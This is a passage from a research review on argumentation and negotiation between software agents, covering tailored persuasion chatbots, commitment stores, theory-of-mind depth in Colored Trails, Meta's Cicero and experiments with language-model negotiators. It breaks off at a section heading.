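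The right argument depends partly on what the listener believes. For example, a student may be reluctant to give up smoking for fear of becoming anxious and losing too much weight, or of snacking and gaining too much. An adviser needs a different reply in each case and may have to guess which one applies. Concerns matter even when beliefs are the same. A professor and a passer-by may both believe that a hospital charity funds cancer research, but the professor may care more about research.

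Hadoux and colleagues built a chatbot to argue about the £9,000 tuition fees at British universities, taking the opposite side from each participant. They wrote 146 arguments and surveyed people to build its model of participants. Groups of 80 people rated how much they believed the arguments, others matched arguments to concerns such as fairness or student finances, and 110 ranked the concerns. The chatbot asked each new participant questions about personality and background, and used the answers to predict which concerns that person would rank higher. Before each reply, it simulated 1,000 ways the conversation might continue and chose the most promising argument, which usually took half a second to five seconds.

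The researchers compared 126 people who talked to this chatbot with 119 who talked to one that chose its counterarguments at random.

| | Tailored arguments | Random arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the chatbot's position | 52% | 49% |
| Did not move | 7% | 14% |
| Moved away from it | 41% | 37% |
| Average change (scale from −3 to 3) | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that tailoring helps, since the change in belief was statistically significant for the tailored chatbot but not for the random one. This is weak evidence, because a significant change in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The average changes were almost the same, and in conversations where the chatbot answered everything the participant said, the random version produced the larger average change, 0.20 against 0.17. Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest and say they need improvement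 or replication.

The experiment also gives evidence about how well Dung's standards predict people's responses. The tailored chatbot answered every argument the participant used in 83 per cent of its conversations, so it won those conversations by Dung's standards. More than a third of the participants in them nevertheless moved away from its position.

More recent work models how a person's beliefs change during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a claim with OpenAI's GPT-5 and report how much they agreed with it after each of GPT-5's messages. About half barely changed their minds. The rest changed their views considerably at the start, then gradually went part of the way back.

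They then built a simulated listener whose beliefs form a small network. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes the listener more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into claims, which the program uses to update the probabilities in the network. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

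Another language model rated how human each listener's behaviour looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, it gave real people 80, the network-based listener 81 and an ordinary language model playing the listener 65. Describing the network in the ordinary model's instructions did not help (it scored 64), so the improvement seems to come from calculating the belief changes explicitly. However, the judge was itself a language model, and Moore and colleagues used the network to imitate listeners, not to choose arguments for real people.

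When developers test a system without people, the choice of simulated listener matters. *ARGUS* (2026) uses a model of the audience's mental state to plan arguments, and a language model playing an opposed listener rates the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 10. With one underlying model, the planned arguments scored 7.9 on average, against 7.4 for arguments the same model wrote directly. But in Moore and colleagues' tests, an ordinary language model playing the listener shifted toward the position of even a deliberately naive persuader, while the network-based listener shifted slightly away from it. A half-point gain with a simulated listener may therefore disappear with a human one.

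## How much of a mental model arguing needs

Kraus and colleagues claim that effective negotiation requires reasoning about the other side's mind, but this leaves open which parts of the exchange require it. An agent might need this ability to state an argument, to choose one that will work, to judge whether a threat or promise is sincere, or to learn from a refusal. Where the ability matters depends on the task and the type of argument.

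### Stating, choosing, trusting and learning

An agent can use its own plan to explain a request. Rahwan and colleagues describe several systems in which an agent justifies a request by truthfully stating its needs, plans and assumptions. The hand robot on Mars can say that it needs a scan because the digging area is dark, without knowing anything about what the camera robot wants.

Threats and promises are harder even to state. Kraus and colleagues' agents make a promise by sending a request and saying what they will do if the listener agrees. Rahwan and colleagues point out that this is a promise only if the listener wants what is offered, and otherwise works as a threat. If the hand robot offers to carry the camera robot's samples back to the lander, but the camera robot needs them where they are, the offer gives the camera robot a new reason to refuse the request.

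Parsons and McBurney (2002), in *Argumentation-based dialogues for agent co-ordination*, draw a similar line. They say that agents need very rich representations of each other to use threats, promises and appeals, compared with agents that only debate whether a statement is true. The types of argument in the 1998 rules differ in this respect, however:

| Argument | Must the speaker know what the listener wants? | Must the listener judge the speaker's sincerity? |
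|---|---|---|
| Reason for a request or refusal | No | Only if it cannot check the reason |
| Appeal to a past promise | No, a record of messages is enough | No, it can check the record |
| Counterexample or appeal to prevailing practice | Only the goal the listener has named | Only if it cannot check the example |
| Appeal to self-interest | Yes, one of its desires | Only if it cannot check the consequence |
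| Promise of a reward | Yes, and how it ranks its goals | Yes |
| Threat | Yes, and how it ranks its goals | Yes |

Choosing a good argument is a separate problem, and it arises for every type of argument. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of travellers who think an airline is unsafe, although its safety record is better than its competitors'. An agent that ignores this mistake may fail to sell them tickets. To do better, it has to know what the travellers believe, including their false beliefs. Kraus and colleagues' claim probably fits this task best, since they wrote about negotiating "effectively".

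Designers have also tried simpler ways to choose an argument. Under one rule by Ramchurn and colleagues, an agent sends a strong argument when it badly needs a deal and does not trust the other side, and a weak one when it trusts the other side and has little at stake. Sierra and colleagues describe an authoritarian agent that threatens whenever it can, and a conciliatory one that accepts any appeal to authority, however poor the justification. These rules need no model of anyone's beliefs, but they determine only how forceful an argument should be. The airline's agent could use them to decide to argue gently, but not to decide to talk about safety.

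How much the speaker has to know also depends on what it wants to change. In another example from Rahwan and colleagues, an agent that knows only a traveller's plan can point out that the plan leaves out a taxi to the airport. To suggest a different destination, the agent has to know the reason for the trip, as the car rental agency did before it suggested flying.

An agent can often find this out by asking, or from a refusal, as A did in the picture-and-mirror example. It then has to store what it has learned, either as a belief about the other agent's mind or as something the other agent has said and now has to stand by.

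### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin developed this second option in 1970. He studied dialogue games, in which players take turns speaking under fixed rules, and gave each player a commitment store, a list of the claims that player has made. Rahwan and colleagues note that Hamblin said these commitments need not be the player's real beliefs. Walton and Krabbe later put more emphasis on commitments to act. They treat a commitment to a claim as a special case, in which the speaker has to defend the claim if someone questions it.

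McBurney, Parsons and others turned the idea into a protocol for buying and selling. For each type of message, the protocol specifies when an agent may send it, what it means, whether anyone has to respond, and how it changes the stores. For example, a seller must wait until someone asks before announcing what it is willing to sell, and the announcement commits it to nothing until it sends a separate message agreeing to a sale. Agents can therefore explore their options without having to retract commitments.

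A short negotiation over the spare part shows how the stores work. In this example, an offer binds its sender if the other side accepts it. An agent must support a challenged claim or withdraw it. An agent that withdraws a claim must also withdraw any claims that depended on it.

| Move | Buyer's commitments | Supplier's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer offers 90 euros for delivery tomorrow. | To pay 90 euros if the supplier accepts | None |
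| 2. The supplier refuses and claims that it cannot deliver before Friday. | No change | No delivery is possible before Friday |
| 3. The buyer asks why. | No change | No change, but it must now give a reason or withdraw |
| 4. The supplier claims that the buyer's warehouse is shut until Friday. | No change | No delivery is possible before Friday; the warehouse is shut until then |
| 5. The buyer claims that the warehouse is open tomorrow and sends the opening hours. | To pay 90 euros if the supplier accepts; the warehouse is open tomorrow | No change |
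| 6. The supplier concedes the point. | No change | The warehouse is open tomorrow |
| 7. The supplier accepts the offer. | To pay 90 euros; the warehouse is open tomorrow | To deliver tomorrow; the warehouse is open tomorrow |

In move 6, the supplier has to withdraw its claim about the warehouse and also its claim about Friday, which depended on the warehouse claim. The rules required the supplier to give a reason, so the buyer did not have to guess what the supplier believed.

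The stores are useful even if the supplier was lying. It might have been short of drivers and used the warehouse as an excuse. Once it withdraws the excuse, it has to accept the offer, give another reason or refuse without one, and the buyer can see which it does. If it accepts and then fails to deliver, anyone with access to the stores can see that it has broken its word.

### Meanings that nobody can check

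Commitment stores are one answer to a dispute over what agents' messages mean. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, published a language so that programs from different companies could communicate. FIPA defined the language's 22 message types by the agents' mental states. For example, an agent that informs another of something must believe it.

A company that buys an agent would want to test whether it follows the standard. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, argues that nobody can do this, because nobody knows how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program. Wooldridge's alternative defines knowledge by the states a program can be in:

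$$\text{agent } i \text{ knows } \varphi \text{ in state } g \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every state } g' \text{ with } g \sim_i g'.$$

Here $g \sim_i g'$ means that the agent has the same memory contents and is at the same point in its code in both states, so it cannot tell them apart. Suppose a supplier's program sets a variable to 1 when a scanner reads a part entering the warehouse, and back to 0 when a scanner reads it leaving. If no part can leave without a scan, the part is in stock in every state where the variable is 1, so the program then knows the part is there and may say so. If staff sometimes remove parts without scanning them, the program does not know the part is in stock, even when it is.

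Wooldridge's language also includes a message for promising to act before some condition becomes true. An agent sends it correctly only if it knows that it will act in time, so anyone able to analyse the agent's code could determine whether the promise is sincere. But a competitor is unlikely to hand over its code. Under this definition, an honest mistake is also a violation, because an agent that wrongly believes it will act in time does not know that it will.

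*A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) rejects defining messages only by beliefs and intentions in most systems where the agents are independent and differ in design, because there is no uniform way to determine what such agents believe or intend. Singh had been making this case since 1998. Many programs have no component that anyone could label as their beliefs, and two programs with identical lists of beliefs may behave differently because the rest of their code differs.

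Definitions of this kind also fit negotiation badly. They require speakers to be sincere, which negotiators often are not. FIPA's rules allow an agent to send an inform message only if it does not think the receiver already believes the content, so two agents that had just agreed on 90 euros could not use one to confirm the price. In human auctions, by contrast, a bid binds the bidder by convention, whether or not the bidder meant to pay. Commitment stores apply the same principle to programs.

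Parsons and McBurney accept that nobody can fully verify an agent's private beliefs, and that a sophisticated agent can always imitate honesty. But other agents can check whether its statements are consistent, ask for its reasons and attack those reasons.

These objections to FIPA's standard are strong, but they concern what a message means, and an agent still has to decide which message to send. At move 5, the rules would also have let the buyer offer more money, threaten to go elsewhere or settle for Friday. It corrected the supplier instead because it saw that a mistake was the only obstacle. The commitment store contained the mistaken claim, but the buyer had to work out what would happen once the supplier dropped it.

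Designers of dialogue games usually treat this choice as a separate task. *Final review and report on formal argumentation system* (Amgoud, Bodenstaff and colleagues, 2006) combines a protocol for persuasion with one for negotiation, then adds policies for the agents that use them. Rahwan and colleagues found in their survey that few researchers had studied how agents should select arguments, partly because a good strategy probably depends on the protocol.

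Public commitments can therefore replace a mental model for defining what a message means, and reduce the need for one when an agent decides whether to trust a promise. They also give an agent some of the information it needs to choose an argument, such as the goals and reasons the other side has stated, but not what it has left unsaid.

### How deep the model should go

Agents can model each other at different depths. An agent with zero-order theory of mind predicts what others will do from what they have done. With first-order theory of mind, it also attributes goals and beliefs to them. With second-order theory of mind, it considers what they believe about its own goals, which a persuader must do to judge whether its threat will seem credible.

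de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, tested how much each level is worth. Their agents played Colored Trails, a game on a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each of two players starts in the centre with four coloured chips and has a secret goal tile three or four steps away. To step onto a tile, a player has to give up a chip of the same colour. It gets 100 points for each step towards its goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. The players take turns to offer trades, and either can accept the last offer or withdraw. Each round costs both of them a point.

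In one example, agent A can get within one step of its goal with two grey chips left over. It needs a white chip for the last step, and agent B has three white chips. B opens by offering a grey chip for A's black one.

**Zero-order.** A knows from earlier games how often others have accepted each kind of trade, such as two chips for one. A would gain 550 points by trading one grey chip for a white one, and 500 by trading two greys for it. If others have accepted one-for-one trades 60 per cent of the time and two-for-one trades 88 per cent of the time, the expected gains are 330 and 440 points, so A would rather offer both greys. A then learns from B's offer that B is less likely to accept a trade that doesn't include the black chip. This makes A more inclined to offer that chip, but A does not consider why B wants it.

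As a **first-order** agent, A considers which goal would have led B to make this offer. If B's goal were the bottom left tile, B would gain only 50 points from the trade, and could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead. If its goal were the bottom right tile, it would gain 600. A therefore thinks the bottom right is much more likely. A can get exactly the chips it needs by giving either two greys for one white, or two greys and the black for two whites. B would prefer the first trade only if its goal were in the far bottom right, so its opening offer gives a first-order agent a reason to keep its black chip, but makes a zero-order agent more willing to give it up.

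At the **second order**, A also considers what B will learn about A's goal from an offer. One of A's possible offers would rule out five tiles as A's goal, while another would rule out only two. A can make the first offer if it wants B to know what would help A, or the second if it wants to reveal less.

De Weerd and colleagues ran 10 series of 1,000 games for each pairing, after 200 practice games, with a new board every time. They also varied the agents' learning speed, which is how strongly an agent changes its expectations after each offer. An agent with a learning speed of zero never changes its expectations.

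| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| Two zero-order agents | Both usually gain, but each does better by adjusting more slowly. If neither adjusts, the talks fail. |
| First-order and zero-order | The talks need not fail, but a zero-order agent that refuses to adjust gets the larger share. |
| Second-order and zero-order | The same as for first-order and zero-order |
| Second-order and first-order | The second-order agent usually gets more. |
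| Two second-order agents | They get similar shares. |

First-order agents had no advantage over zero-order ones, although the researchers had expected each extra level to bring a higher score. A first-order agent saves a negotiation that would otherwise fail, but the other side gets most of the benefit.

They had also expected deeper models to increase the total gain, but found no direct evidence of this. The best zero-order pairs gained a total of over 400 points in about four rounds. Second-order pairs never reached that total, partly because they negotiated for longer. But zero-order agents have a reason to become more stubborn, which eventually ruins the outcome for both. When two second-order agents negotiate, the learning speed that gives each agent its best score also gives the pair its best total.

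De Weerd and colleagues then had 27 students play eight games against each type of agent. On average, the students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agent and 50 points less than the first-order agent, and their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's. The students' offers also looked more second-order when they played against the second-order agent, although nobody had told them that the agents differed.

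In these experiments, third-order reasoning appeared only in a program that watched the students and classified their offers. An earlier study by the same researchers, in which each game had only one round, found no further benefit above the second order. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) found a slightly higher limit. Two agents made simultaneous offers to a third, which accepted the better one or neither. All three could see each other's goals. When both bidders modelled others, third-order agents did better than second-order ones, but fourth-order agents did not improve significantly on that. When the rival was zero-order and the board and goals stayed the same, reasoning above the first order did not help.

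The value of a model also depended on how much changed between games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a zero-order agent with a zero-order rival gained 14.8 points on average, and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the figures were 0 and 22.0.

The zero in that comparison is partly due to how the zero-order agent was designed. It learned about each board separately, so on a new board it still asked for all the chips and offered nothing. The zero-order agents in the 2015 experiments also faced a new board every time, but they did well because they generalised from the number of chips in each trade. A good rule of thumb can therefore provide much of the benefit of a mental model.

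The agents in both studies exchanged only offers, and the minds they modelled were much simpler than those in the 1998 rules. Even so, second-order agents in the two-player game used some offers much like arguments. Early in a negotiation, they often made offers they expected the other side to reject, to change its beliefs and get a better counter-offer.

### What a model can cost

An agent with a wrong model of its partner can do worse than an agent with no model. De Weerd and colleagues' agents assume that their partners learn as fast as they do, so a first-order agent that rarely adjusts expects its partner to be just as stubborn. When such an agent had to make the first offer to a zero-order partner, it expected to lose more than it gained by negotiating and withdrew instead, so both got nothing. A first-order agent that adjusts quickly expects its partner to give up soon, and concedes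 too much to prevent this.

An inaccurate model of another agent can still be useful. Second-order agents did well against first-order agents even when they were wrong about how fast those agents learned. They benefited from knowing that the other side was trying to work out their goal.

Deeper models also take much more computation. In a Colored Trails game with eight chips, there may be about 100 ways to divide the chips, and there are 12 possible goals. To evaluate all its possible offers, a first-order agent has to work out the other side's best reply to each offer for every goal, which takes about $100 \times 12 \times 100 = 120{,}000$ evaluations. For a second-order agent, each possible reply requires a similar calculation from the other side's point of view. Without shortcuts, this multiplies the total by 1,200, to 144 million.

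An argument can also reveal more than the speaker intends. Suppose the buyer's production line has stopped, which makes next-day delivery of the spare part worth 300 euros to it. The buyer could explain this to show that the request is urgent. But if the supplier will accept 69 euros and thinks the buyer's limit is 98, an even split gives a price of 83.50, and learning the real limit would raise that price to 184.50. A speaker therefore has to consider what else the listener will infer from a reason, which again takes second-order reasoning.

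Drawing inferences about the other side also exposes an agent to deception. A first-order agent in Colored Trails infers its partner's goal from the partner's offers, so a second-order partner can choose offers that suggest the wrong goal. The second-order partner cannot mislead a zero-order agent this way, because a zero-order agent does not consider its partner's goal. This may help explain why second-order agents did no better than first-order ones against zero-order partners.

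### When hiding an argument gains nothing

An agent that can never gain by holding back an argument does not need a model of the other side to decide what to reveal. In 2008, Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson found conditions under which holding back never helps. In their model, each agent gives a neutral judge some or all of its arguments, cannot invent new ones, and wants the judge to accept as many of its own as possible.

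The judge uses another of Dung's standards, the grounded extension. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Suppose a car dealer, a buyer and a manufacturer have these arguments about an SUV:

- Dealer: It is safe, because it did well in a crash test.
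- Dealer: It is cheap to insure, because it did well in that test.
- Buyer: The test does not count, because it was on last year's model.
- Manufacturer: This year's model has the same frame.
- Dealer: The factory changed the frame in the spring.

The buyer's argument attacks the dealer's first two arguments, the manufacturer's argument attacks the buyer's, and the dealer's last argument, about the frame, attacks the manufacturer's. If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts the dealer's argument about the frame and rejects the manufacturer's. The buyer's argument then stands, so the judge rejects the dealer's first two arguments, which are based on the test. If the dealer doesn't mention the frame, the manufacturer's argument defeats the buyer's, and the judge accepts the dealer's first two arguments instead of only the last one.

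The dealer has a reason to hide the argument because it harms two of the dealer's other arguments through a chain of three attacks. An argument harms the one at the end of a chain if the number of attacks is odd, and helps it if the number is even. Rahwan and Larson proved that if no agent has an argument that attacks another of its own, directly or through an odd chain, each agent does best to reveal all its arguments, whatever the others do.

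An agent can rarely check this condition alone, because the chains may run through arguments that only other agents know. The theorem also assumes that agents care about how many of their arguments the judge accepts, but negotiators usually care more about the deal. For example, the buyer with the stopped production line could win every argument about how urgent its order is and still pay 100 euros more because it brought up the urgency.

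## Whether language-model negotiators use what they know about the other side

In most earlier designs, an agent's opponent model is a separate part of the program, so a designer can read the model's estimates and trace how they lead to an offer. Some new agents still work this way. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, describe a robot that bargains with people. The robot uses a formula to set its target utility, based on the time left, the person's recent offers and changes in the person's facial expression. It separately estimates the person's utility to help tell concessions from selfish moves.

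A language-model negotiator usually has no such parts. Its designer writes a prompt describing its role, its preferences and the issues, and the program adds the conversation so far before each turn. The model then writes a message, which may contain an offer, an argument or an acceptance. Many models first write out some reasoning, which often includes guesses about what the other side wants. But no formula connects those guesses to the offer, so the model can describe the other side correctly and still make an offer that doesn't reflect the description.

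### Cicero's planner and its messages

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, combined a language model with a separate planner to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. The players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises are not binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, explain how Cicero's planner controlled the conversation. It predicted each player's next moves from the board and the messages so far, assuming that players try to do well but also tend to play as people usually do after such a conversation. It then chose Cicero's best move and, from the listener's plausible moves, the one that would help Cicero most. The language model wrote a message to fit this pair of moves, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria. Filters removed messages that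 made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

Cicero's opponent model consisted mainly of predicted moves. It checked whether the sender of a message would gain by doing something other than what the message said, but did not explicitly classify messages as lies. Cicero's average score in 40 online games was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero owed this success to persuasion. They ran 24 more games with human players, and Cicero won 20. Before each round of talks, they recorded what every player planned to do. They counted a player as persuaded if it then made an unplanned move that someone had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 per cent. The players knew that a program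 was taking part and often worked out which player it was, which may have made them less willing to follow its suggestions.

The researchers also had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with only three copies able to send messages. They sent Cicero's normal messages in some games and random messages from old games in others. The most useful kind of message, limited to game actions, gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero seems to have won mainly through strategy, although messages may matter more against people than against copies of itself.

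Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their planner could not control when Cicero explained its actions, asked questions or strategically revealed information. Agents that argue rely on these kinds of message.

### A seller that knows what the buyer wants

Later negotiators often leave out the planner and let the language model decide what to offer. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents benefit from knowing the other side's preferences. A buyer and a seller, both running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service package and accessories.

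The researchers drew new preferences at random for each negotiation. Each agent's utility was a weighted sum over the terms, rescaled so that the agent's reservation value was 0 and its ideal deal was 1. The researchers set the reservation value at the worst contract the agent was allowed to sign, so almost any permitted deal was better than none. An informed agent also received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

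| Who knows the other side's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance alone would produce a loss as large as the seller's in nearly one experiment in ten. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016, a loss well within the range of chance. The safer conclusion is that the information helped the buyer and did not help the seller.

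The instructions do not easily explain this. The prompt instructed informed agents to treat the other side's critical items as leverage, concede nothing without getting something in return, and offer just enough to get a deal. Other parts of the prompt stressed reaching agreement, which may have encouraged concessions, but both sides received that advice.

The agents also understood the information they were given. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's written reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right over roughly 70 per cent of the time. Uninformed agents were less accurate but still did better than chance. Before any offers, one informed buyer noted that the seller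 wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, and cared little about the trade-in or down payment. This shows that the informed agents read and remembered the list they were given, which is easier than working out preferences from offers.

### Concessions without a return

To find out why the information did not help, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the agent's previous one, using two measures:

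$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\; d_f\,\Delta_f), \qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

The first, $c$, is the agent's concession, which covers every term $f$ that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. $\Delta_f$ is the change in the agent's offer on that term, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d_f$ is 1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of it and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. The second, $g$, is the agent's own gain. It averages the changes in the agent's $K$ most important terms, counting a change as positive if it goes in the direction the agent wants, which is given by the sign of the weight $\theta_k$.

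Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price, and cuts it from $43,000 to $37,000. The seller's permitted price range is $30,000 wide, so the concession is 0.2. If the seller's three most important terms are the price, the trade-in value and the delivery time, and it changes only the price, its own gain is $-0.2/3 \approx -0.07$. If it also asks for something in return, by reducing the trade-in value from $10,000 to $5,000 (half the permitted range), its gain is $(-0.2+0.5)/3 = 0.1$.

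The agents seldom made offers of the second kind. When they conceded something, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative, and it was lowest when they knew more than their partner. Qwen sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to withhold what they believed the seller wanted. DeepSeek agents were accommodating as both buyers and sellers.

The own-gain measure is rough because it ignores how much each of the top terms matters. If the seller in the example gives price a weight of 0.4 and the trade-in value 0.1, the second offer lowers its utility by 0.03 despite the positive score. But the final contracts show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers that conceded on the car model or interior did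 not get a noticeably higher price than sellers that got their choice.

In 123 sales of sedans, the final price was closely related to the first price anyone proposed, and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this influence of the first number anchoring. An agent that used its knowledge of both sides' priorities should have moved the price further from a poor starting point when price mattered a lot to it.

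Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade concessions. Before each offer, both agents had to write a plan containing a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal was almost unchanged, at 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it, while failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent. That rise may be partly chance, since both experiments included a condition with no information and no plan, and its failure rate was 13 per cent in one and 5 per cent in the other.

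In one conversation, for example, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller answered with free accessories in return for a $5,000 allowance. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but both agents were demanding a better figure for the trade-in allowance. The template did not require them to consider how the other side would answer or how one trade might lead to the next.

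Preference information brought the agents' deals closer to Pareto efficiency. Without the trade plan, the average distance from efficiency fell from 0.084 when neither agent was informed to 0.053 when both were. The agents used the information, but mainly to find deals that suited the other side.

### What agents infer from a conversation

Cosentino and colleagues gave agents the other side's preferences directly, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested whether agents can work them out from a conversation. They designed 40 negotiations with known right answers, covering job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation had five issues, each with five possible settings, and both sides had a private table of the points they would get for every setting. The researchers could therefore calculate the value of all 3,125 possible deals and identify every Pareto-efficient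 one.

They also controlled how the two sides' interests fitted together:

- Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the agents could trade them.
- One issue mattered equally to both, and they wanted opposite things.
- On another issue, both sides wanted the same setting.
- The last issue mattered little to either side.

Two families of language models, which the paper does not name, played each negotiation four times. They swapped roles, and in half the runs the researchers allowed them to misrepresent their priorities. The agents reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of the 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average. But the average deal lost 20.5 per cent of the joint value available, and only 0.7 per cent of deals were Pareto-efficient. In 76.6 per cent of deals, the agents did not choose the best option on the issue where they wanted the same thing. Lying explains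 little of the lost value, because honest agents lost 19.5 per cent and agents free to mislead lost 21.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues compared these deals with a random choice among the deals both sides would accept. Random deals lost 24.1 per cent of the value, so negotiating helped a little. On the issue where the two sides agreed, a random deal would have done about as well as a negotiated one. People make a similar mistake, often assuming the other side wants the opposite of what they want.

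The researchers then had a language model answer 2,880 questionnaires about the transcripts, keeping the transcripts fixed and changing one other detail at a time. Each questionnaire asked what one negotiator's partner cared about. Reading a transcript from a negotiator's point of view, the model identified the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess. Its estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by about 23 points out of 100.

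In one test, the model read the transcript as an outsider to the negotiation who had a points table of its own. It named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6 per cent of the time when its table matched the partner's preferences, but 51.6 per cent of the time when its table reversed them, although the transcript was the same. The model was partly attributing its assigned preferences to the partner. This can be reasonable when evidence is scarce, because people in similar positions often want similar things, but the best trades in a negotiation depend on differences between what the two sides want.

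Other details had less effect. Making the partner's messages more assertive or more accommodating changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Calling the partner senior or junior did not change accuracy, though the senior label slightly raised estimates of the partner's reservation value.

Li and colleagues also tested second-order theory of mind by asking the negotiator what its partner believed about it. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they infer the partner's mental state. But the same model answered all the questionnaires, so it was predicting its own reading of a transcript it had already seen, and two different models might agree less often.

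Negotiations with more accurate models of the partner ended in only slightly better deals. The more accurate half lost 20.0 per cent of the value, and the other half lost 21.3 per cent. The more accurate half also found the shared interest in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent for the other half. Li and colleagues measured accuracy only after the negotiations, so these figures cannot show that a better model of the partner causes a better deal.

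### Adding an estimator or a protocol

If a language model does not reliably use information about the other side when making offers, a designer can do part of the reasoning outside the model. In the sports-facility negotiation described earlier, Konishi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 agents a separate Bayesian estimate of each party's preferences, which made full agreement more common.

Their program uses the language model to turn each remark into a simple statement, such as "this party prefers issue $x$". Under a hypothesis $h$ about the party's weights, the likelihood of that statement is

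$$P(\text{prefers } x \mid h) = \frac{w_x}{\sum_m w_m},$$

so a party is more likely to speak up for an issue that matters more to it. The program multiplies this by the likelihood of the party's latest offer and updates its estimate.

In the earlier spare-part example, the supplier's first concession raised the probability that it cared more about price than delivery to 82 per cent. Suppose the supplier now says that delivery matters most. Under the hypothesis that price has a weight of 0.8, the likelihood of this remark is 0.2, and under the opposite hypothesis it is 0.8. The probability that price matters more falls to

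$$\frac{0.82 \times 0.2}{0.82 \times 0.2 + 0.18 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53.$$

A single sentence from the supplier has nearly outweighed the evidence from the offer. That is useful if the supplier is honest, but a bluff would have the same effect.

In Konishi and colleagues' study, agents without an estimator proposed a workable deal at some point in 97 per cent of trials, but ended with one in only 76 per cent. When every agent had the combined estimator, these figures were 98 and 89 per cent. The agents could already find workable deals, and the estimates seem to have helped them recognise and keep these.

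Albayaydh and Zhao instead controlled the messages. Google's Agent2Agent standard specifies how agents from different companies exchange messages, but not what counts as a valid offer. Albayaydh and Zhao added rules for alternating offers and a program that checks each message before delivering it. The program rejects messages that break the rules, such as an offer sent out of turn, and flags an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one.

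They tested this on the division of two goods. In the basic version, the agents prefer different goods, and each gets 2 units of utility from every item of the good it prefers and 1 from every item of the other. Their combined utility is highest when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but achieves only 75 per cent of that maximum. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum achieved in negotiations that reached a deal, from 30 trials per condition.

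| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message types | Fixed types with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 84% | 83% |

In free conversation, both models did about as well as an equal split. Fixed message types helped the larger model, even though the protocol did not estimate anyone's preferences. The checker barely improved the average result but made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model. Both models are small by current standards. In a third task, three agents tried to divide five jobs and succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts, partly because of flaws in the experiment.

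Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy in such an auction is to bid what the item is worth to it, whatever its rivals think. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one and otherwise varied between 75 and 100. The bidder who valued the item most still won every time. A protocol can remove the need for an opponent model, but the agent still has to recognise the best strategy.

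### Newer models and real goods

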